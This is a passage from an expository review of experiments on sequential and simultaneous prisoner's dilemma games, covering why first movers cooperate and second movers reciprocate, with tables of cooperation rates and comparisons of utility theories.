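| Hashimoto and colleagues, Study 1 (no money) | 42 | 55 | 76 | 1 |
| Hashimoto and colleagues, Study 2 | 56 | 75 | 91 | 7 |
| Khadjavi and Lange, students | 37 | 63 | about 60 | 0 |
| Khadjavi and Lange, prisoners | 55 | slightly lower | about 60 | 3 |
| Schneider and Shields, R = 3 | 29 | 34 | 30 | 6 |
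| Schneider and Shields, R = 4 | 36 | 45 | 39 | 5 |
| Schneider and Shields, R = 6 | 50 | 52 | 57 | 4 |
| Schneider and Shields, R = 20 | 30 | 39 | 37 | 3 |

Second movers behave most consistently. Hardly any of them cooperate with a defector, and among the Asian and American participants in the first six rows, between 61 and 91 per cent return cooperation. Clark and Sefton's 2001 experiment on returned cooperation used sequential games, and Shafir and Tversky found much less returned cooperation in 1992. The Californian students returned cooperation less often, though 57 per cent did so when it cost them only a dollar.

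### How solid is the first-mover effect?

First movers cooperated more than simultaneous players in every row except the one for prisoners. The gap ranges from 2 to 27 points, but much of the evidence is weaker than the consistent pattern suggests.

In Study 1 by Hashimoto and colleagues, the difference between 55.3 and 42.1 per cent was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in twenty. But each student answered for all the positions in one sitting, and some may have felt that different questions called for different answers. Study 2 avoids this problem by putting different people in each position. In that study, 39 of 52 first movers (75.0 per cent) and 31 of 55 simultaneous players (56.4 per cent) cooperated. This difference is also significant, but it would not have been if one more first mover had kept the money.

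People cooperated more in Study 2, where they played for money, than in Study 1, where they only imagined doing so. The studies also differed in the participants' ages and in how they took part, so money may not be the reason. Terai and Yamagishi's *交換関係の形成と互酬的協力行動への期待* describes a more direct test by Kiyonari and colleagues, who compared a game that determined participants' pay with one that did not affect it. People who played for their pay cooperated more and expected more strongly that their partner would return cooperation.

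We can learn little about national differences from the results by country. Hayashi and colleagues expected a sense of control, the belief that one's own cooperation will bring about the partner's, to matter more in Japan, and general trust to matter more in the United States. Americans cooperated 20 percentage points more as first movers than as simultaneous players. In Japan the gap was 27 points in Watabe's experiment and 21 in Kiyonari's. Cooperation in the simultaneous game differed by 18 points between the two Japanese groups, about as large as the effect of moving first.

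Khadjavi and Lange found that students cooperated much more as first movers (63 per cent) than in the simultaneous game (37 per cent), while prisoners cooperated slightly less as first movers. Most headlines were about the simultaneous game, in which more prisoners than students cooperated. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in Public Radio East's *The Prisoners Dilemma Tests Women In and Out of Jail* (2013), pointed out that the main differences between the two groups were barely significant even at the looser 10 per cent threshold. Averaged over simultaneous players and first movers, the two groups cooperated equally often. Lange told the Los Angeles Times that students may find it easier to guess what other students will do, and that prisoners may hesitate to risk being exploited by someone whose behaviour they can't predict. Prisoners were also more likely to meet again afterwards, so the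 game may not have felt like a single meeting to them. Once the researchers controlled for participants' other social characteristics, only coffee drinking was associated with cooperation, which is a reason to be cautious about explanations drawn from samples of this size.

### Average cooperation and mutual cooperation

The rates above are enough to calculate the other two outcomes, again in per cent. For Kiyonari's participants, the sequential average is a minimum, calculated as if no second mover cooperated after a defection. For the prisoners, the sequential figures are upper limits, calculated as if first movers cooperated as often as simultaneous players, although they actually cooperated slightly less.

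| Experiment | Average, simultaneous | Average, sequential | Both cooperate, simultaneous | Both cooperate, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watabe and colleagues | 56 | 73 | 31 | 62 |
| Hayashi and colleagues, United States | 36 | 45 | 13 | 34 |
| Cho and Choi | 46 | 48 | 21 | 40 |
| Kiyonari and colleagues | 38 | at least 48 | 14 | 37 |
| Hashimoto and colleagues, Study 1 | 42 | 49 | 18 | 42 |
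| Hashimoto and colleagues, Study 2 | 56 | 72 | 32 | 68 |
| Khadjavi and Lange, students | 37 | 50 | 14 | 38 |
| Khadjavi and Lange, prisoners | 55 | about 45 or less | 30 | about 33 or less |
| Schneider and Shields, R = 3 | 29 | 24 | 8 | 10 |
| Schneider and Shields, R = 4 | 36 | 33 | 13 | 18 |
| Schneider and Shields, R = 6 | 50 | 42 | 25 | 30 |
| Schneider and Shields, R = 20 | 30 | 28 | 9 | 14 |

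Mutual cooperation at least doubled in the first four experiments when one player moved first, except in Korea, where it rose from 21 to 40 per cent. The average cooperation rate in Korea still barely changed, because 27 per cent of second movers exploited a cooperator and none cooperated with a defector.

Among the Californian students, average cooperation falls in all four games when one player moves first, although first movers cooperate more and slightly more pairs reach mutual cooperation. The four results are not independent, because they come from the same 150 people. The students also always played the simultaneous games first, and some may have changed their approach between games. Still, the fall has a simple explanation. Simultaneous players sometimes cooperate with a defector because they cannot see the other player's choice, while second movers can see it and almost never cooperate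 after a defection. When few second movers return cooperation and first movers are only a little more willing to offer it, nothing makes up for this loss.

How much the fall affects earnings depends on the payoffs. In the game used by Hashimoto and colleagues, every gift of 500 yen adds 500 yen to the pair's total, whatever the other player does. Average cooperation therefore determines the players' total earnings. In Study 2, they earned an average of about 862 yen each in the sequential game and 782 in the simultaneous one. In the game with R = 3, a pair earns 8 dollars when one player exploits the other, 6 when both cooperate and 4 when both defect. Mutual cooperation therefore raises the students' combined earnings when it replaces mutual defection, but lowers them when it replaces exploitation.

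First movers responded to the payoffs in the right direction, but much less sharply than predicted by the simplest model of reciprocators and money-minded first movers. When R was 6, a first mover could expect 3.87 dollars from cooperating and 2.20 from defecting. If all first movers had known this and cared only about money, all of them would have cooperated, but only 52 per cent did. When R was 3, they could expect 1.60 dollars from cooperating and 2.30 from defecting, yet 34 per cent cooperated. Payoffs also matter when the same players meet repeatedly. According to *Empirical evidence on repeated sequential games*, moving in sequence then raises cooperation by about 40 percentage points when incentives to cooperate are intermediate, and has little effect when they are very low or very high.

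### When one player gains more from cooperating

In many exchanges one side has more to gain than the other. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric payoffs in simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma games*, found that unequal payoffs reduce cooperation in the simultaneous game. In the sequential game the effect depends on who moves first, and cooperation is highest when the player with the worse payoffs moves first. Each participant played one simultaneous game and one sequential game, in every role. Under all three payoff tables, second movers cooperated more often after the first mover cooperated than players did in the simultaneous game.

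The two unequal games of Schneider and Shields fit this pattern and help explain it. In the smaller game, mutual cooperation gives one player 4 dollars and the other 6. When the students chose simultaneously, 24 per cent of those who would get 4 dollars cooperated, as did 36 per cent of those who would get 6, so both players cooperated in about 9 per cent of pairs.

Advantaged and disadvantaged students each cooperated 37 per cent of the time when they moved first. When the disadvantaged player went first and cooperated, 57 per cent of the advantaged second movers did the same, so both players cooperated in 21 per cent of pairs. When the advantaged player went first and cooperated, only 35 per cent of second movers did the same, and both cooperated in 13 per cent of pairs. An advantaged second mover gives up only 1 dollar by cooperating, since exploiting the first mover pays 7 instead of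 6. A disadvantaged second mover gives up 3 dollars and also ends up with less than the partner.

The gap was wider when payoffs were five times as large. Both players cooperated in 21 per cent of pairs when the disadvantaged player went first, in 9 per cent when the advantaged player did, and in 6 per cent when they chose simultaneously. In both games, average cooperation rose when the disadvantaged player went first, but only by 1 point in the small game and 4 in the large one, and it fell when the advantaged player went first. If two people can choose the order, then, the one with less to gain should go first, although that person may feel less inclined to.

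### People would rather not go first

After participants had chosen, Hashimoto and colleagues explained all three situations again and asked them to rate how much they would like to be in each, from 1 to 7. In both studies, people wanted to go second and did not want to go first. In Study 2, going first had an average rating of 3.59, below the scale's midpoint of 4, while going second averaged 4.99 and choosing simultaneously fell between the two. Yet the people who went first cooperated more than those who chose simultaneously, and 91 per cent of second movers said they would cooperate in return.

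Going second is attractive because second movers face no risk and can keep the money if they like. People preferred choosing simultaneously to going first, which is harder to explain. Given how others behaved in Study 2, a person who gave the 500 yen could expect 907 yen by going first but only 564 by choosing simultaneously. A person who kept it could expect 574 yen by going first and 1,064 by choosing simultaneously. So the average ranking makes financial sense for people who intend to keep the money, but most participants in the simultaneous and first-mover groups gave it. For a giver, going first was slightly better than going second and copying the first mover's choice, which was worth 875 yen.

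The participants did not know these figures, and some may have expected far fewer people to reciprocate. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the reluctance may be particularly Japanese. They cite Yamagishi's theory that people in East Asia tend to rely on secure relationships instead of building trust with strangers, and research in which Japanese participants tried to avoid offending others. They could not test this because they had no participants from other countries. People also gave their ratings after making their choices, so they may have been justifying those choices.

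This reluctance to go first affects how the other experiments should be interpreted, because in all of them the experimenters decided who went first, and a first mover could not wait for the partner to begin. Outside the laboratory people often can wait, as Hume's farmers did. Hashimoto and colleagues propose letting participants choose which version of the game to play. In an earlier version of their study on unequal payoffs, Ahn and colleagues gave players a more limited choice, the option of not playing. They found that this option raised cooperation among those who stayed in when payoffs were equal, or when payoffs were unequal and the disadvantaged player went first.

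## Why do second movers return cooperation?

A second mover who has just seen the other player cooperate can take T instead of R at no risk. In the experiments above, 30 to 91 per cent cooperated anyway. Their motives are easier to study than those of simultaneous players, who may defect because they are selfish or because they fear the other will. According to *Empirical evidence on repeated sequential games*, a second mover faces no strategic uncertainty. Miettinen and colleagues therefore treat second moves as clear evidence of preferences, while first moves also depend on beliefs about others.

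This inference can be wrong. Some participants misread the payoffs or choose carelessly. Others may bring habits from everyday life, where they usually meet the same people again and benefit from returning favours. The strategy method may also distort some answers, though it seems to have little effect on replies to cooperation. Beliefs matter again if Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger are right that people respond to what they think the first mover expected of them.

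### Altruism and joint gains

The simplest explanation is that second movers care about the other player's payoff, or the total the two players earn. If so, they should also cooperate with defectors, at least when doing so costs them no more than cooperating with cooperators.

Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, had participants in Britain and the United States play ten games, each against a different partner. Participants learned the result after each game. The first mover's choice influenced cooperation more than any other factor examined, including country, gender, payoff size and the number of games already played. Clark and Sefton concluded that people were reciprocating and were not unconditionally altruistic.

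Dhaene and Bouckaert's payoffs make the comparison especially clean, because cooperating cost the second mover 2 euros and gave the partner 6 whatever the first mover had done. They put 132 business and economics students at the University of Antwerp in two rooms, first movers in one and second movers in the other. Each second mover learned what their partner had chosen and replied once. Of the 27 second movers who faced a cooperator, 10 cooperated, while none of the 39 who faced a defector did. If the first mover's choice had made no difference, the probability of all 10 cooperators being in the first group would have been less than 1 in 20,000.

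Miettinen and colleagues used a game in which T, R, P and S were 50, 30, 10 and 5. Returning cooperation cost the second mover 20 units and gave the partner 25, while cooperating with a defector cost 5 and gave the partner 40. An altruist who would pay 20 to give 25 would surely pay 5 to give 40, and someone who cared about the total payoff would also have more reason to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. Yet 47 per cent of second movers cooperated after cooperation and only 16 per cent after defection. These rates are also hard to explain if second movers only want money and sometimes make mistakes, because people should make expensive mistakes less often.

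### The price of returning cooperation

A reciprocator might instead follow the rule "do what the other did" and refuse on principle to exploit a cooperator. The payoffs should then make little difference. Clark and Sefton found, however, that significantly fewer second movers returned cooperation when the temptation payoff T was twice as high. But doubling T also made the total payoff higher when the second mover exploited the first than when both cooperated. Second movers who cared about the total therefore had a new reason to defect, in addition to having to give up more money to cooperate.

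Gächter and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing payoffs for which mutual cooperation always gave the highest total. In their eight games, R was 500, T was 600 or 800, P was 200 or 400, and S ranged from 20 to 180. Baader and colleagues later repeated the experiment with students at the University of Nottingham. The analysis covers the 106 online participants and 143 students who finished.

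The table shows the percentage who answered as reciprocators in each game. The second column gives the lowest value of β, Fehr and Schmidt's measure of how much a player dislikes being ahead, at which a player would return cooperation.

| T, R, P, S | β needed | Online participants | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 500, 200, 20 | 0.17 | 42 | 44 |
| 600, 500, 400, 40 | 0.18 | 48 | 48 |
| 600, 500, 200, 90 | 0.20 | 36 | 38 |
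| 600, 500, 400, 180 | 0.24 | 44 | 36 |
| 800, 500, 200, 20 | 0.38 | 39 | 33 |
| 800, 500, 400, 40 | 0.39 | 35 | 38 |
| 800, 500, 200, 90 | 0.42 | 33 | 28 |
| 800, 500, 400, 180 | 0.48 | 27 | 32 |

Most people changed their answer at least once, including 74 per cent of the online participants and 71 per cent of the students. Among the online participants, 13 per cent reciprocated in all eight games and 13 per cent always defected. Among the students, 10 per cent always reciprocated and 19 per cent always defected. Anyone who follows the matching rule regardless of the payoffs would always reciprocate, so the share who always reciprocated is an upper limit on how common such people are.

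When the second mover's gain from exploiting a cooperator (T − R) rose from 100 to 300, the share of reciprocators fell by about 9 percentage points among both online participants and students. When the first mover's loss (R − S) rose by 70 or 140, the share rose by about 6 points online and 7 among students. The gain had the larger total effect, but it also varied over a wider range. In the online data, a 50-unit increase in the gain lowered the chance of reciprocating by about 2.5 points, and the same increase in the loss raised it by about 2.7. Many comparisons between individual pairs of games are not statistically significant, but the direction was the same in all sixteen.

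In a later laboratory study, Baader and colleagues found that the gain had about four times as much effect as the loss. Their study included games in which T was only 400, so second movers earned most by cooperating. This probably explains part of the difference, since even selfish people switch from defecting to cooperating when T falls below R.

Whether people reciprocate depends on the payoffs, so a label like "reciprocator" describes how a person plays a particular game. In the published version (2024) of their study, Baader and colleagues conclude that reciprocating results from people's concern for others combined with the game's incentives, and is not a fixed trait. Earlier experiments found that people who reciprocate in a sequential prisoner's dilemma also tend to do so in public goods games, in which group members decide how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. Baader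 and colleagues see no conflict with their conclusion, because a person with a strong enough concern for others would reciprocate in both games.

### Mistakes and habits

Some participants started to reciprocate when the gain from defecting (T − R) rose, which no sensible preference explains. So some answers were mistakes, and mistakes alone might produce the pattern in the table. If selfish people make mistakes more often when these cost little, they will "reciprocate" more when T − R is small. They may also "reciprocate" more when the first mover has more to lose, because fewer first movers will then cooperate. The second mover's answer is then less likely to count, so a mistake costs less on average.

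Baader and colleagues designed the laboratory study to separate mistakes from concern for the other player. They recruited 194 Nottingham students and had half of them play as second movers in 64 games with no feedback. The experimenters fixed the response to defection as defection, so these students chose only how to respond to cooperation. In the 16 games where T was 400, cooperating earned the second mover 100 units more than defecting, and 97 per cent cooperated. When T was 600, defecting earned 100 units more, but the cooperation rate stayed well above zero. A selfish person who makes mistakes should choose the better-paid option about equally often in both cases. But Baader and colleagues note that second movers may have expected more first movers to cooperate when T was 400, which would have made their responses matter more in those games.

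The researchers then estimated how much weight each second mover put on the first mover's payoff, allowing for mistakes and for beliefs about the first mover. They obtained usable estimates for 70 of the 97 second movers. The average weight was 0.41, and the weight on their own payoff was 0.59. Someone with these weights would give up 1 unit if the other player gained at least 1.4. The weight on the first mover's payoff was significantly above zero for 64 of the 70. A model with only selfishness and mistakes correctly predicted 80 per cent of their choices, and adding the weight raised this to 89 per cent. Most of the people left out made choices that were too regular for the method, including 12 who always took the higher payoff and 6 who always cooperated.

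Habit is harder to rule out. If people return cooperation because they are used to meeting the same partners again, they should do it less as they get used to playing with strangers. Clark and Sefton found that cooperation declined over their ten games, although some participants may have been reacting to partners who had cheated them. Online, the chance of reciprocating fell by about 2 percentage points from one game to the next, even though nobody had learned what any partner did. Baader and colleagues attribute this to a higher rate in the first game, and found no significant change from game to game among the students. An earlier experiment by Brosig, Riechmann and Weimann, in which the same people played three times within three months, also found a decline. Some returned cooperation may therefore come from habit or unfamiliarity with the game, but in the studies with several games,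 much of it remained after the first game.

### Comparing six utility functions

A dislike of inequality is one of the theories that fit much of the evidence so far. Miettinen and colleagues compared six theories using data from their 96 students in Zurich. Each student chose a first move and a reply to each possible first move, and estimated how often other second movers would cooperate.

These three choices put every student into one of eight groups. For each theory and each group, the researchers looked for the strength of preference that made the choices of as many students as possible optimal, given those students' own estimates. The hit rate is the share of students whose choices the theory can explain. Because a theory that allows almost anything will have a high hit rate, the researchers also calculated a score that subtracts the share of possible observations the theory allows. For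 this score, they sorted students into only four groups, by their replies as second movers.

| Theory | What the player cares about | Hit rate, eight groups | Hit rate, four groups | Score, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Own money | 28% | 28% | 0.16 |
| Altruism | Own money and the other's | 44% | 40% | 0.02 |
| Inequity aversion | Own money and equal payoffs | 60% | 53% | 0.28 |
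| Conditional welfare | Both payoffs, with more weight on the other's when ahead | 82% | 76% | 0.26 |
| Reciprocity | The same, but with less concern for someone who defected | 83% | 76% | 0.26 |
| *Homo moralis* | Own money, and what would happen if everyone acted the same way | 83% | 70% | 0.33 |

Altruism has the lowest score because it cannot explain any of the reciprocators. The ranking of the other theories depends on the method. *Homo moralis* has the highest score, but when the researchers fitted the theories by a standard statistical method with the same four groups, conditional welfare and reciprocity did best. With all 96 students in one group, inequity aversion did best. There are too few data to show which theory is best. Two of the researchers, Ernst Fehr and Jörgen Weibull, had helped to develop inequity aversion and *Homo moralis* respectively.

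Conditional welfare explains more of the students than inequity aversion does, mostly because of the limits each theory places on people's preferences. Fehr and Schmidt assume that a person who is behind never wants the other to get even more. Conditional welfare allows this, so it can explain most of the 15 students who cooperated with a defector. Without the limits, the two theories would be mathematically identical and would explain 95 per cent of the students. The comparison therefore depends a good deal on whether the 15 were generous or just mistaken, and we can't tell which from one choice each.

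Another explanation, *Homo moralis*, is that reciprocators partly follow Kant's rule of acting as they would want everyone to act. If everyone cooperated first and returned cooperation, each would get 30. If everyone cooperated first and then cheated, each would get 50 or 5 with equal chance, or 27.5 on average. Returning cooperation is therefore only 2.5 better under the moral rule. Exploiting a cooperative partner earns a second mover 20 more, which is worth 10 on average because each player has an even chance of moving second. A player must therefore put at least four fifths of the weight on the moral rule to return cooperation. The theory fits 33 of the 36 reciprocators, but only if all of them care much more about the rule than about their own earnings.

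### Is it a response to kindness?

In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory, second movers respond to the first mover's intentions. Dhaene and Bouckaert tested the theory by asking players about their beliefs before play and paying a bonus of 3 euros for each accurate answer. First movers estimated on average that 28 per cent of second movers would return cooperation, and 37 per cent did. Second movers, asked to guess the first movers' average estimate, guessed 30 per cent.

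The researchers then checked whether each choice earned the player the most money or was the best reply to the other player's kindness or unkindness. Every second mover passed, but those who faced a cooperator could not have failed, because defecting earned the most money and cooperating returned the kindness. Beliefs did not affect this part of the test. Only the 39 replies to defection could have contradicted the theory, and inequity aversion also predicts those replies. A more demanding test would check the theory's prediction that second movers are more willing to cooperate if they think the first mover expected nothing in return.

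Baader and colleagues tested for kindness in another way, by varying P. A first mover who cooperates gives up a guaranteed P, so P should affect how kind the choice looks. P should not affect a second mover who cares only about the final payoffs, since it is no longer possible once the first mover has cooperated. Only 4 of 68 second movers put a significantly different weight on the first mover's payoff when P changed, fewer than the 7 or so expected by chance at the significance threshold used.

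This is evidence that second movers don't respond more strongly to greater kindness, but it has two weaknesses. When P is higher, the first mover takes a bigger risk by cooperating but also offers the second mover a smaller improvement, and the two effects may cancel out. Also, if second movers feel equally grateful for any cooperative first move, this would appear in the estimates as a higher weight on the first mover's payoff, which could not be distinguished from ordinary concern for the other's earnings.

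Baader and colleagues suggest they found little reciprocity because people respond more strongly to unkindness than to kindness. Dhaene and Bouckaert's second experiment, a small bargaining game with students in Leuven, gives this idea little support. Only 4 of 44 responders gave up 3 euros to deny 7 to a partner who had proposed an unequal split, whereas 10 of 27 second movers in the prisoner's dilemma had given up 2 euros to reward a cooperator. The prisoner's dilemma can't show how much people would pay to punish, because defecting against a defector also earns the second mover more. An experimenter could separate kindness from concern about payoffs by letting a die choose the first move. Second movers who care only about payoffs would cooperate as often as before, while those who respond to kindness would have no reason to.

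## Why do first movers take the risk?

A first mover who cooperates risks the worst payoff in the game, yet between 34 and 83 per cent of first movers in the experiments above cooperated. Some may have calculated that enough partners would cooperate in return to make the risk worthwhile. Others may have wanted the partner to gain regardless of what they got back, felt that their own cooperation would bring about the partner's, or followed a habit from everyday life, where people usually deal with each other again. One person can have several of these motives. Because they all lead to cooperation here, researchers can only tell them apart in situations where they would lead to different choices.

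### A bet on the partner's answer

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2014), in *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, studied this bet with 160 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. If the first mover defected, both players got 10 units and the game ended. If the first mover cooperated, the second could also cooperate, which gave each of them 14, or defect, which gave the first mover 7 and the second 17. The trust threshold is therefore three sevenths, or about 43 per cent. Every student chose as second mover, then as first mover, and learned only afterwards which role would count.

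Across the whole experiment, 72 per cent of participants made the same choice in both roles. Cooperating first is worth 7 + 7*b* + *f* to a player, where *b* is her estimate of the chance that her partner will return cooperation and *f* is any satisfaction she gets from cooperating itself. The choices may match because people who would return cooperation expect others to do the same, which raises *b*, or because they like cooperating in either role, which raises *f*.

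The researchers asked 60 of the students to guess how many of the nine others in their session would return cooperation, and paid them for accuracy. Students who cooperated as first movers had guessed 6.2 on average, and those who defected had guessed 2.7. Students' guesses were also in line with their own choices as second movers. Fifty of the 60 chose the first move with the higher expected payoff given their guess. All 17 who expected three or fewer cooperators defected, and all 13 who expected seven or more cooperated. The ten exceptions all defected after guessing four, five or six. Six of them had guessed four, which makes the expected payoff from cooperating only about 1 per cent higher than from defecting, so a slight dislike of risk would explain their choice.

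Psychologists call this tendency to expect others to resemble oneself the consensus effect. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2009) point out in an earlier version of the paper that it need not be a mistake. Someone who knows nothing about nine strangers has only her own choice as evidence of how people in that room behave. The effect may also explain why first movers' choices in Schneider and Shields's games were only loosely related to the true odds, since each had to rely on her own guess.

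The researchers told another 60 students the actual number of others who would return cooperation, so the students could learn nothing more about the others from their own second moves. Among students told the same number, those who would return cooperation were still about 26 percentage points more likely to offer it than those who would not. The difference is just short of significant at the 5% level (p = 0.056). The paper also reports a gap of three to seven points for what seems to be the same comparison, and the two figures cannot be reconciled. Since all the students had just chosen their second moves, some may have chosen their first moves only to be consistent with them.

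People who return cooperation also tend to offer it. Differences in belief explain much of this link, but apparently not all of it. If the remaining link is real, it is a problem for the theories of Fehr and Schmidt and of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger. Both predict that, when beliefs are the same, people who return cooperation are, if anything, less willing to offer it.

Asking students to guess about second movers also made them more likely to cooperate first. Of the 40 students who neither made a guess nor learned the true number, 27.5 per cent cooperated first, compared with 55 per cent of those who guessed and 57 per cent of those who learned the number. Yet 55 per cent of the first group would have returned cooperation, so cooperating first was worth 10.85 units on average and defecting 10. Many students apparently did not realise that cooperating was worth more on average until the researchers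 made them think about the odds.

### Wanting the partner to gain

An altruistic first mover cooperates to help the partner. In the game that Hashimoto and colleagues used, a gift helps the partner equally whether the giver moves first or both players choose simultaneously, so an altruist has the same reason to give in either case. But first movers gave more often than players who chose simultaneously. Altruism can't explain that difference, though it may explain some of the giving in both games.

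The students who guessed how many others would return cooperation provide a sharper test of altruism. Someone who expected three of the nine others to do so would lose two thirds of a unit on average by cooperating first, and her partner would gain 6. Even mild altruism should make that worthwhile, but nobody who guessed three or lower cooperated. However, most of these pessimists would have exploited a cooperator themselves, so they were probably the least altruistic students, which weakens this evidence against altruism.

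Seven of the students who learned how many others would reciprocate cooperated, although the number was too low to make cooperation profitable. Five of the seven would also have reciprocated as second movers. A general wish to help therefore seems to motivate a few first movers, perhaps one in ten.

That wish may depend on what kind of person the partner is. In a model by David Levine, people care more about others they believe are altruistic. An optimistic first mover then has two reasons to cooperate, because she expects a better return and cares more about her partner. Blanco and colleagues list this model among the theories that fit their results, along with one by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin in which people care about the total payoff and about whoever has least. The experiment does not show which of these theories is right.

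### The feeling of control

Yamagishi and his co-workers, including Watabe and Hayashi, started from the idea that many people see the dilemma as an assurance game, in which they want to cooperate if their partner does. Such players need a reason to expect their partner to cooperate. According to Hayashi and colleagues, this expectation can come from general trust in other people or from a sense of control over the partner's choice.

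A first mover can influence the second mover's choice. If Omar is a reciprocator, Nora's giving bread causes him to give cheese, and giving it for that reason is hard to distinguish from making a good bet. In the simultaneous game she has no such control, because Omar can't respond to a choice he can't see, but people may feel that they have it anyway. *Magical thinking* (Daley and Sadowski, 2017) cites the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on this "illusion of control", in which people bet more on a coin about to be tossed than on one already tossed but still hidden.

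The best-known evidence of this kind from the prisoner's dilemma comes from *Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992). Many players defected when they knew the other player's choice, whether it was to defect or to cooperate, but cooperated when they did not know it. This is odd, because someone who would defect in either case should also defect without knowing which one holds. It also conflicts with the idea that people want to return kindness, since the players were less generous to a known cooperator than to someone who might have defected.

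Daley and Sadowski explain the result with a model in which each player acts as if there were some probability, α, that the other will match her choice. Suppose Nora also thinks that half of her neighbours give when their choice is independent of hers. Giving is then worth 3α + 1.5(1 − α) to her, and keeping is worth α + 3(1 − α), so she gives if α is above about 43 per cent. Once she has seen the other player's move, she can no longer imagine influencing it, so she keeps. In these games she behaves the same way as an evidential decision theorist who thinks that others resemble her, but Daley and Sadowski treat her reasoning as an error.

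A simpler explanation is that people do not think uncertain situations through. *Thinking through uncertainty* takes this view, and *The disjunction effect in choice under uncertainty* (1992) explains it for choices in general. People may have one reason to choose something if an event happens and a different reason if it does not, but when they don't know whether it will happen, they may have no clear reason and choose something else. If Omar has cheated her, Nora keeps her bread to protect herself, and if he has given, she keeps it to gain more. If she doesn't know, neither reason comes readily to mind. As evidence, people stop being inconsistent once they become aware of what they would choose in each case.

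Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found the same pattern by asking players for their beliefs instead of telling them what the other had done. She also found it in a version with unequal payoffs and in a game that was not a dilemma. A wish to bring about mutual cooperation can't explain the pattern in a game without a dilemma, so this favours the simpler explanation. Blanco and colleagues discuss later work by Croson in which asking for beliefs lowered cooperation in games where defecting is the dominant choice. In their own sequential game, the same request doubled cooperation among first movers, who earned more by cooperating. In both cases, thinking about the partner moved people towards the choice that earned them more.

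Other researchers have not reproduced Shafir and Tversky's finding that second movers who know their partner has cooperated are less likely to cooperate than simultaneous players. In all twelve comparisons set out earlier, from seven studies, these second movers were more likely to cooperate, though sometimes only by a few percentage points. Morris, Sim and Girotto (1998) offer an explanation for both patterns. As Yamagishi and colleagues describe it, people follow two rules of thumb. One is to match what the partner does, as an end in itself, and the other rests on the illusion of control. Matching still applies after a player has seen the partner's move, but the illusion of control does not. Second movers would then cooperate more or less often than simultaneous players depending on which rule is stronger in a given group or setting.

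Kiyonari, Tanida and Yamagishi argued that the setting has to feel like a real exchange. In their experiment, real pay raised cooperation and widened the gap between first movers and simultaneous players. But money can't be the whole explanation, because Hashimoto's undergraduates were unpaid and were also much more willing to return cooperation than to cooperate without knowing their partner's choice.

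### Which mistake is cheaper

Yamagishi's group later replaced the illusion of control with a broader theory, the social exchange heuristic. It starts from the fact that people outside the laboratory are rarely sure that an encounter is a one-shot game. They may meet the partner again, or the partner may tell others what happened. A person can therefore make two mistakes. She can cooperate when defecting would have had no consequences, and miss the extra payoff from defecting once. Or she can defect when it does have consequences, and lose all the gains from future exchanges with that partner or the whole community.

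In the game that Yamagishi and colleagues used, each player could keep 400 yen or give it to the partner, who then received 800. Mutual cooperation is worth 400 yen more to each player than mutual defection. Suppose defecting could end a relationship of ten further exchanges. A player who defects saves 400 yen now but risks losing 4,000, so cooperating is more profitable if the chance of ending the relationship is above one in ten. A habit of cooperating can therefore be profitable overall even if defecting would usually not have ended the relationship. The habit does not extend to partners who clearly do not want a relationship, because there is none to preserve.

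The theory predicts that people cooperate less when nothing suggests an exchange with a particular person. In the first experiment, 78 Japanese first-year students read about the simultaneous and sequential games. The researchers assigned some to play one of the games straight away, always as first mover in the sequential game, and let the rest choose which game to play. Of those who played straight away, 71 per cent gave their money, compared with 37 per cent of those who had the choice. Before choosing, the first group put the chance that a second mover would return their cooperation at 56 per cent on average, and the second group put it at 40. The trust threshold in this game, 50 per cent, lies between the two averages.

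Three quarters of the students who had the choice picked the simultaneous game, where cooperation is usually lower, but this explains little of the difference. If they had cooperated as often as the students assigned to each game, about 65 per cent would have given their money. However, Yamagishi and colleagues acknowledge that students who compared the two games may have seen more clearly that keeping the money pays. Six of the seven who chose to go first gave their money.

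The second experiment avoided this problem by having all 105 participants choose simultaneously how much of 800 yen to give away. The researchers told half of them that they already had a partner, and the other half that a random draw would match them after everyone had decided. Payoffs and anonymity were the same for both groups. Those told they had a partner gave 335 yen on average, and the others gave 219. Afterwards, 94 per cent of the first group and 73 per cent of the second said they would be more satisfied with mutual cooperation than with exploiting their partner.

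These results support the theory, with some reservations. The difference was mostly among men, who gave 421 yen with a partner and 239 without, while women gave about 200 either way. The second group was told that the draw would settle "whose money goes to whom", and some may have thought that the person who received their money would not be the one who gave to them, which would be an ordinary reason to expect no return. The experiment also had no first movers, so it shows that a sense of being in an exchange raises cooperation, but not that it is why people go first.

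### Going first when nobody can see

If first movers cooperate because they feel in control, they might do so even when the second mover cannot see their choice. For such games, Weber, Camerer and Knez's idea of virtual observability predicts that players will reach the outcome backward induction would give if the hidden move were visible, as long as that outcome is also an equilibrium of the real game. Otherwise the timing makes no difference. In the stag hunt, the rule predicts that both hunters choose the stag. In a prisoner's dilemma, it predicts that two selfish players defect, as they would anyway.

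Capra and colleagues also define a stronger version, in which the first mover wrongly believes that the second will see the move and respond to it. If Nora held this belief and thought that more than a third of her neighbours were reciprocators, she would give her bread even if Omar had to decide before looking outside. This resembles the illusion of control, but Daley and Sadowski's players expect the other player to copy them, while Nora expects Omar to respond in whatever way suits him.

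The researchers tested both versions with 108 participants at the Claremont Colleges in California. In their trust game, the investor could send up to 4 units, and the trustee decided how much to return without seeing the investment. The money changed hands only if the return matched the investment. Under the stronger version, investors who go first should send everything, and trustees who go first should return nothing. But investors sent 1.94 units when they went first and 1.98 when they went second, and trustees' returns also hardly differed with the order of moves.

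In the Traveler's Dilemma, players could claim between 4 and 8 units, and the equilibrium claim is 4. The stronger version predicts that the first traveller expects to be undercut whatever happens, and so claims the maximum. Timing had the opposite effect. First movers claimed less than second movers, 5.57 against 6.14 on average, and made the lowest claim more often than when they chose simultaneously. Capra and colleagues suggest that going first made people think harder about strategy.

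Neither game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers suggest that concerns about fairness may have hidden a small timing effect in the trust game. Still, the trust game is more like a prisoner's dilemma than the other game is, and its investors did not take more risk merely because they went first. This makes it more likely that first movers in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate because their partner will see what they did.

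### Not knowing one's place in the line

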